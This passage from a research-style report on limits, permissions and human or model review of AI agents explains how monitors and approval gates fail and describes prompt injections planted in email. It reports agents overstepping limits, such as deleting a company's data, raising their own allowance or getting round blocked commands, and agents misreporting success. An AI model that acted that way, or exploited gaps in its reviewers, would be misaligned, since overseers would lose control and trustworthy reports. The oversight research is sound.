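The harness asks a reviewer to approve any action that would exceed a soft limit and blocks any action that would exceed a hard limit. Banks have long applied both kinds of limit to their traders, and an error at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 tested both.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked only the figure that should have shown the total value. Because a data feed was down, that figure was −58,000,000, so the order looked right.

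A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The hard limits had already removed $248 billion of orders, but they applied to each order separately. The main limit was $2 billion per order, and the average order was about $1.3 billion. 349 orders could have totalled $698 billion without exceeding that limit. The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket of orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA found that such a limit would have prevented the incident.

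Later controls suspended most of the remaining orders. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the orders that were left, 14 minutes after placing them. The firm lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

This case shows why a designer might want both soft and hard limits, though it can't show how often soft limits fail, since nobody reports the days on which a trader reads a warning and stops. The soft limit on the whole basket was $100 million, less than twice the intended sale. The hard limit in New York was 69 times the intended sale, because a limit that nobody can override has to leave room for the largest legitimate trade. A soft limit can be tighter because a reviewer can override it, but that also makes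 it less reliable. For the storage agent, the company might require approval above $100 and refuse everything above $1,000, so that a careless approval could cost at most $1,000.

Limits also need maintenance. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. The firm raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and did not review it until after the error. An expiry date on the increase would have forced a review.

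In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that reject orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be erroneous. The broker must control these limits itself, so a customer's trading program can't loosen them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for agents, with hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and a human deciding matters of judgement, such as whether a seller is appropriate.

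### Agents that share a budget

A spending limit can fail if several agents draw on the same budget at once. Suppose 20 agents each check the remaining budget, see $100 and spend $50. Each payment is within the limit, but together they spend $1,000, which is $900 over budget. In general, if N agents each spend s after reading the same remaining budget R, they overspend by N · s − R.

The solution is to reserve the money before spending it. The payment system approves a request only if

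spent + reserved + requested ≤ limit

and it must make this check and record the new reservation in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first two agents then reserve $50 each, and the system refuses the other 18 or refers them to a person. When a payment succeeds, its reservation becomes spending, and when one fails, the system releases the money. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the payment succeeded, the system should keep the reservation until it finds out.

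AESP includes outstanding reservations in its totals. Dakota sets money aside for scheduled payments, but warns developers that looking up the remaining budget doesn't reserve any of it, so another payment may use the money first. A separate check, made when the payment is due, decides whether it goes through.

Another solution is to divide the money in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, an agent that hands work to another gives it part of its own allowance and can no longer spend that part. This prevents double spending without a shared count. But if 20 agents divide $100 equally, each gets $5, and none can make a $50 purchase even if the others spend nothing.

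### How payment systems record a user's consent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), developed by Google, records the user's consent in a signed document called a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In direct mode, which is a confirmation gate, the user sees and signs the final purchase. In autonomous mode, the user signs constraints beforehand, and the agent chooses a purchase and signs it with its own key. The payment companies and the merchant check that the purchase meets the constraints.

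The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) treats the agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the user gives consent must not involve a language model, and ordinary code must do all the checking. AP2 also recommends that an autonomous mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes every form of limit in the table above except a separate budget for each payee. It can also restrict payments to named payees. For example, a user could allow up to twelve monthly payments of at most $100 to one seller, with a total budget of $1,000. If every payment were $100, the budget would run out after ten payments.

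A budget works only if somebody keeps a running total. Farigate, which sells software for checking AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence limits but does not yet enforce them. If no other company in the chain tracked the total, an agent could exceed a signed $1,000 budget even though each payment passed Farigate's check.

A mistake in the limit itself can also be costly. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Another gives 20000, which means $200. A developer who read that number as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000 in a single payment.

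Common standards for agent payments may follow. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops authentication standards, is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which records what the buyer wanted, as starting points for its work in this area.

The card networks have added similar controls. Visa's integration with ChatGPT offers spending limits, required approval steps and lists of approved merchants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026). Visa and Mastercard also supply tokens that replace the card number and carry the user's limits on purchase amounts, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. The payments company Stripe offers a one-time virtual card whose value equals the purchase amount. The merchant can't charge more than that or charge the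 card again, but the card doesn't protect a user whose agent picks the wrong product. Payment executives told Mint that agents had bought goods from fake online stores that never delivered them.

The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard does not support one-time cards as a solution and prefers tokens. With either method, the user's limit has to be passed to the payment system to be enforced. A user who tells an agent to spend no more than $50 but gives it an ordinary card number has set no enforceable limit, and may have little recourse against the bank if the agent overspends. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, US law on electronic transfers from consumer accounts generally treats a payment as authorised if the consumer gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Credit-card rules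 leave more room to dispute a purchase.

In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, the security executive Aaron Painter advises giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance, which requires no new protocol. If the account has no overdraft or automatic top-up, the agent cannot spend more than the balance.

### Caps on the agent's own computing costs

An agent also costs money to run, so a loop can be expensive even if the agent buys nothing. Suppose an agent retries a failing step every ten seconds at 20 cents per attempt. It may predict each time that the next attempt will work, and it will spend $72 an hour, or $4,320 over a 60-hour weekend. A $50 cap would stop it after about 42 minutes.

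Concordat keeps separate budgets for tool calls, dollars and tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The run stops when any of them reaches zero. The software also limits the model's next response to the tokens that remain, so that one long answer doesn't overshoot the budget by much. It doesn't have model prices, so the developer's application has to report the cost in dollars.

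An early version of Concordat failed to enforce a dollar budget after it ran out. It also let an agent increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative amount. The next version fixed both faults. A developer can find the first kind of fault by setting a tiny budget and checking that the agent stops.

A cap can also stop useful work. According to Under30CEO's *AI Pricing Shock*, users of an agent called Grok Bot reported in November 2026 that their usage meters had jumped to 100% with no matching activity, and one user had to halt an update to a paid product. A warning before the agent reaches its cap gives a person time to raise the limit or to let the agent finish a step that would be harmful to leave half done.

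### Credentials for one task

A company can limit an agent's permissions much as it limits spending, through the credential the agent uses to reach a service, such as a password or an access key. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agents' purchases, finds that several lines of research recommend tying permissions to a narrow task instead of granting standing authority over an account.

The company could issue the storage agent a key that only lets it list and read files in the test environment and that expires after an hour. A person would have to issue another key before the agent could delete anything. The first key would also limit the damage if the agent mistook the live system for the test system. Broad credentials remove this protection, as happened when an agent with an over-broad token deleted the data of the software company PocketOS.

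Lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build* apply the same idea to approvals. The person approves one exact action, including its target and the conditions that make it safe. The system stores a digest, a short code computed from those details, and refuses to act if they have changed. In the slides' example, the approval works once and expires after 15 minutes, and the system rechecks the conditions just before acting. This keeps the system from acting on an outdated approval, such as one given for an idle volume that has since come back into use.

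### A test of permissions that only shrink

Nobody can write a separate set of permissions by hand for every request, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task, while ordinary software controls how they change. The rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and the harness blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list sent by email. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the rule-writing model proposes allowing both. A program called a solver compares the old and new rules and finds that the new ones allow more, so they need approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to messages sent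 to that name, and this change takes effect automatically.

One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The rule-writing model might fall for it and propose permission to send email, but the solver would flag this as an expansion, and the reviewer could refuse it. If A is the set of calls that the rules allow, an update takes effect without approval only if

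A(new) ⊆ A(old)

The agent's confidence plays no part in this comparison.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks of planted instructions, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these figures measure how well the narrow rules work without human review. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would get few requests after approving the initial rules.

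The guarantee covers changes to the rules but not their correctness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. The benchmarks also tested attacks by outsiders but not an agent's own mistakes. An agent tidying up storage needs permission to delete some of it, and a rule that lets it delete test-exports will also let it delete the invoices.

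## Experiments on whether reviewers catch dangerous actions

A confirmation gate, a check-in or a soft limit prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses the harmful action. In the storage example, asking for approval was better than forbidding deletions only if the reviewer caught more than 96.1% of the harmful ones. In experiments so far, human reviewers have caught a much smaller share than that, and model reviewers have usually come closer.

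### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic gave the same commands to the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

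The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the model stopped 937 (89%). Both stopped the same 137 commands, the model alone stopped 800, and the tester alone stopped 6.

| | Model stopped it | Model let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the model, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the model alone. The gain is small partly because the testers caught so few commands, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the model. They refused 15% of the commands that the model stopped, but only 5% of the 116 it let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

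If reviewers did equally well with the storage volumes, the average result per deletion would be about −165 with a tester and −14 with the model, compared with −190 without review and 0 with a ban. They would probably do worse, because a command to delete a shared volume doesn't look dangerous.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's refusal rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' drop may be due to which testers got that far, since those who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones.

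The testers also had little reason to worry about a command that could damage only a test environment, and developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic was assessing its own product, in an article that announced the model reviewer as the new default. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each reviewer refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have stopped all 1,053. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a developer would catch at work, although these limitations would need to have a very large effect to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

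### How the model reviewer decides

Claude Code's model reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It withholds the results because they may contain instructions planted by outsiders.

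Limiting what the reviewer sees makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. But the reviewer became worse at recognising unauthorised actions when Anthropic let it see everything. It missed the fewest unauthorised actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

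In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tool calls) | Real unauthorised actions missed (52 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the mistaken refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. With 52 cases, a true miss rate between about 9% and 30% is consistent with the result. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excluded actions whose danger nobody noticed. The 17% miss rate is therefore weak evidence about hazards that neither the agent nor the user considered.

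In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good. Anthropic considers the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. Few of the 1,053 testers seem to have been that careful.

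The reviewer did much worse in a test of unclear consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but not how far the agent could go to achieve it. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without review. When agents lacked the usual command for cleaning up old resources, they often edited the files that recorded those resources instead. Among the 160 actions that the reviewer did see, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict the 17%, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer.

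OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on synthetic cases in which an agent took too much initiative, for instance by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Auto-review refused 90.3% of them. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, but those users may have approved some requests they should have refused. The 90.3% figure doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's reviewer, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

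Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't catch harm done inside. They also say it isn't a defence against a model deliberately hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Reviewers who lack the facts

An approval prompt may not contain the information a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Later, the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has copied raw invoice records into the file.

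Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of which would have violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
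| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them better may have helped too, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Fatigue can't explain much of the 55%, because each person made only 12 decisions. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use, so people there have less reason to be suspicious. The best display took twice as long to review as the simplest one. With 100 requests a day, that would mean about 55 minutes instead of 27, which might lead people to stop reading.

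Model reviewers don't get tired, but they too can lack facts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of programming tasks. Within each pair, the user makes the same request and the agent runs the same command. The command does what the user wants in one task, while in the other, code inside the program it starts also deletes or overwrites something important.

Wu and colleagues tested a reviewing model that read the whole conversation. It let harm happen in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless ones. They then had the harness run each command in an isolated container, hold back the output and show the reviewer what had changed. If the reviewer refused, the harness restored the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8% and mistaken blocks to 1.0%. When the reviewer had to predict the effects instead, harm happened in 3.9% of the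 dangerous tasks, but the reviewer still blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless ones.

In one case, the user asked the agent to update a database's structure. The agent's command did this but also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer refused to approve the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the command that updated the structure.

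The harness can't undo an email or a payment, so the container used for a trial run must have no network access. A trial run also shows what an action does, but not whether anyone will object to it. A trial deletion of test-exports would list the deleted invoices, but the reviewer would still need to know that the finance team has no other copy.

### Checking an agent's answers

Reviewers at a check-in often have to judge work the agent has already done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three Microsoft studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 people from a large technology company.

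In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists every step the agent takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, but only three participants noticed.

The second study tested shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

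In the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record of steps and highlighted the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. They judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of only two judgements out of 48.

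Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped only in that they rejected two fewer correct answers. It also raised their average confidence in judgements that missed an error, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but even with several minutes per answer and nothing else to do, participants missed almost half of the errors.

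One reason may be that the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by building their displays from a record of the agent's actions, and Wu and colleagues avoided it by using observed changes to files.

### Approval fatigue

Another explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests, nearly all harmless, stop examining each one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work, rather than growing trust in the agent.

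Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports from users whose agents had damaged files. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, a prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. A better prompt might have helped in these 31 cases, but not in those where approval was automatic.

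Doctors and nurses have had similar trouble with computer alerts for years. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 clinicians to compare two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through, in which case they should accept fewer reminders when more arrive at once. Or they may get used to a reminder, and should then accept it less often as the months pass.

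The records supported the first explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But seeing more patients made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. The study was observational, so other differences between clinicians may explain some of the pattern. If agents' users behave similarly, removing repetitive requests should help more than redesigning the prompt every few months.

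*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that having fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

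| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model approved eight routine actions and the participant decided the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed their decisions without improving them, since they then approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about under these rules.

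Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the study is only weak evidence against it. Some participants may also have been happy with the extra actions. For example, 88% of those who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as excess because nobody had asked for it.

### Prompts that are hard to dismiss

A designer can make a prompt harder to dismiss if people aren't paying attention. Clinicians ignore many drug warnings, especially those that seem unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely prevented clinicians from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect.

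Penn Medicine reports that clinicians gave up the second prescription after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But after six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had delays in getting a drug they needed, though none were harmed.

In a hospital, unlike in the storage example, a mistaken refusal can be as dangerous as a mistaken approval. An agent that controls anything urgent therefore needs a reviewer who can respond quickly and is willing to refuse.

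A newer trial, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), compared an interruption with a passive warning. It covered 596 visits to neurology clinics by patients whom a statistical model had identified as at higher risk of attempting suicide. A pop-up interrupted the clinician in about half the visits, chosen at random, and a notice appeared in a side panel in the rest.

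Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice. But they documented an assessment in only 63 of the 121 visits where they chose to do one in response to the pop-up, though some may have talked to the patient without writing it down. Counting only documented assessments, the rates were still 22% with the pop-up and 4% with the notice. Similarly, a gate is more likely to get a response than a warning in an agent's log, but a click on "approve" is weak evidence that anyone checked the action.

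### Telling the two explanations apart

Let a be the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer reads properly, and k the share of those that the reviewer then recognises as dangerous. The reviewer stops

a · k

of them. Early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers stopped about 17%. They may have read every command and recognised only 17% of the dangerous ones, or read only 17% and recognised all of those. In the first case they need better prompts or more knowledge, and in the second they need fewer prompts or a stronger reason to read them.

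The answer probably depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, which a professional tester should usually have recognised after reading them properly. Approving them therefore suggests inattention, but not necessarily fatigue, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, attention alone wasn't enough because the danger often lay in earlier steps that the simplest prompt didn't show. The shared storage volume is a danger like this.

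An experiment could test whether testers miss dangerous commands mainly because of missing information or fatigue by varying the number of prompts and the information in them independently. Some testers would see the dangerous command after five prompts and others after fifty. Within each group, half would see only the command and half would also see its effects. If missing information is the main problem, showing the effects should help even after five prompts. If fatigue is the main problem, testers should catch most of the dangerous commands after five prompts, whether or not they see the effects, and far fewer after fifty.

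The experimenter could also show testers the prompt again after they approve it and ask what the command would do. Testers who can now explain the danger probably didn't read the prompt properly the first time, while those who still can't lack the necessary facts or expertise. The test should include plenty of harmless requests and count how often testers refuse them. Ideally, it would run in developers' own projects, with the harness secretly blocking the dangerous command.

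## Usage records of approvals and of interruptions by users

In the experiments on reviewers, someone had to answer a dangerous request. In ordinary use, people can also turn off approval prompts or stop an agent before a prompt appears. Companies and research groups have analysed logs of what users do.

### How a person stops an agent

In human-initiated review, a person steps in without being asked. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) defines an intervention as a person temporarily switching the system off, taking detailed control or changing a setting, with the system taking over again after a certain time or event. For example, the head of the company might stop the storage agent, move the invoices somewhere safe and then let it continue tidying.

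According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, pressing Escape in Claude Code stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. Background subagents (agents started by the main one) have a separate stop command, which the user must enter twice within three seconds. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, the user can stop the agent by pressing Escape twice within half a second or by pressing Ctrl+C. If the user has queued more requests, each press of Ctrl+C first removes one of them. When stopped, Copilot finishes any file it is writing and abandons its other planned changes.

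Software that controls Codex can interrupt the agent or steer it, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. An interruption ends the agent's turn, which is the work that follows a user's message. Steering sends the agent a new message while it works. Only an interruption reliably stops the agent, because steering depends on the agent reading the message and acting on it.

To stop an agent in time, a person also has to see what it is doing. Claude Code normally shows calls to connected tools as a single summary line, such as "Called slack 3 times", and the user has to open a separate view for the details. If the storage agent worked through a connected tool, the screen might show that it had called the storage service three times, but not that one call deleted test-exports.

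Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. Claude Code can restore files to their state before an earlier message, but Anthropic warns that this covers only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools. It doesn't reverse changes made by shell commands or, usually, by subagents. Copilot can't restore files larger than 10 MB, or any files from a turn that changed more than 500 files. GitHub says in one place that Copilot leaves the user's own later edits alone and in another that it reverts them, so a cautious user would copy them before rewinding. Neither product's rewind function can restore a deleted cloud storage bucket.

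### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

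Anthropic attributes the two trends to people moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. The trends are also separate averages, so they don't show whether the users who turned off approvals are the ones who interrupt, which matters a great deal for safety.

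Averages over all users would be even harder to interpret because so many users are new. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so fewer than one in five of those active at the end could have been active at the start.

Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline is consistent with experienced users interrupting more often, because it was measured per session rather than per turn and the agent improved over the period.

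People seem to supervise long or complex work less closely. On Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks appeared to involve a human in some way, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they did not.

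Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examines Claude Code records from other companies and finds a much larger difference. A human was active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of the shortest 90%. Part of this gap arises because human input ends a turn by definition, so a turn can become very long only if nobody steps in. The data also don't show whether a user who stepped in was stopping the agent or giving it more information.

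### Why users interrupt and why the agent stops itself

Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns, and group the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
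| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent's list contains only things the agent had identified as missing, such as a password or a decision. Only the users' list includes corrections, excessive or stalled work, and changed requirements. An agent that had noticed its mistake could have corrected it, and it can't detect that a user has changed their mind. For example, a user who recognises the name of a shared volume might interrupt the storage agent with a correction it would never have requested.

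The same error can appear in either list, depending on whether the agent notices it. When a request is vague, an agent that notices the ambiguity asks about it, while one that confidently picks the wrong meaning gets interrupted. The list of users' reasons is less complete, since the five in the table cover only 68% of interruptions. At least 14% of interruptions had nothing to do with an error.

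People who use agents to browse the web step in for similar reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) lists mistakes, repeated useless actions and choices that don't match the user's preferences. It also describes users who stopped an agent before it had done anything wrong, to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. They did this particularly on tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors.

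Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. It asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. These developers are early adopters and may not be typical, and the two analyses may count questions differently, so it isn't clear whether questions or interruptions are more common for most users.

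These developers objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted it, so most objections came after the agent had finished its turn. At that point, a developer can still reject some code but cannot stop an email the agent has already sent.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers object to. A model found 16,118 cases in 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The agent had violated an explicit instruction in 38% of cases, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, usually by claiming success too early. The categories can overlap. Misreporting is a particular problem for human-initiated review, because a person who relies on the agent's progress reports has no reason to step in.

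Only 11 of the 16,118 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse, although the model's severity ratings matched those of experts only 64% of the time. In most of the 11, the agent had crossed an explicit boundary, for instance by finalising a software release without confirmation. A mandatory approval step for releases would have paused that action even if no one was watching.

Of the problems that the logs showed were resolved, 91% were resolved only after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Tang and colleagues counted an error only if the developer complained about it, so the 3% is not the share of all errors that agents correct. The count leaves out most errors that the agent fixed first, as well as those that the developer quietly repaired or never noticed. The invoices in test-exports would enter such a record only if somebody noticed they were missing before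 the session ended.

### How many prompts a gate would produce

A confirmation gate prompts the user more often when the actions on its list are more common. Anthropic found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls on its public API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 720 of 10,000 actions needed to go outside the sandbox. Auto-review, the model reviewer, refused seven of them. The agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

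| When the user gets a prompt | Prompts per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Before every irreversible action, at Anthropic's rate | 8 |
| Before every action outside the sandbox, at OpenAI's rate | 72 |
| Only when Auto-review refuses and the agent can't find another way | 0.3 |

SWE-chat sessions average about 110 tool calls. At these rates, a session of that length would produce about one prompt under the first rule and about eight under the second. The third rule would produce about one prompt every 30 sessions.

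The figure of eight per 1,000 assumes a gate that recognises irreversible actions perfectly. Let b be the share of actions that are irreversible, g the fraction of those that the gate holds, and f the fraction of reversible actions that it also holds. The number of prompts per 1,000 actions is

1,000 · [b · g + (1 − b) · f]

With b = 0.008, g = 1 and f = 0.05, the user gets about 58 prompts, only eight of which concern irreversible actions. Most of the prompts are therefore about actions the user could undo, even though the gate is right about 95% of reversible actions. Lowering f to 0.01 would reduce the total to about 18. Because irreversible actions are so rare, the number of unnecessary prompts depends almost entirely on f.

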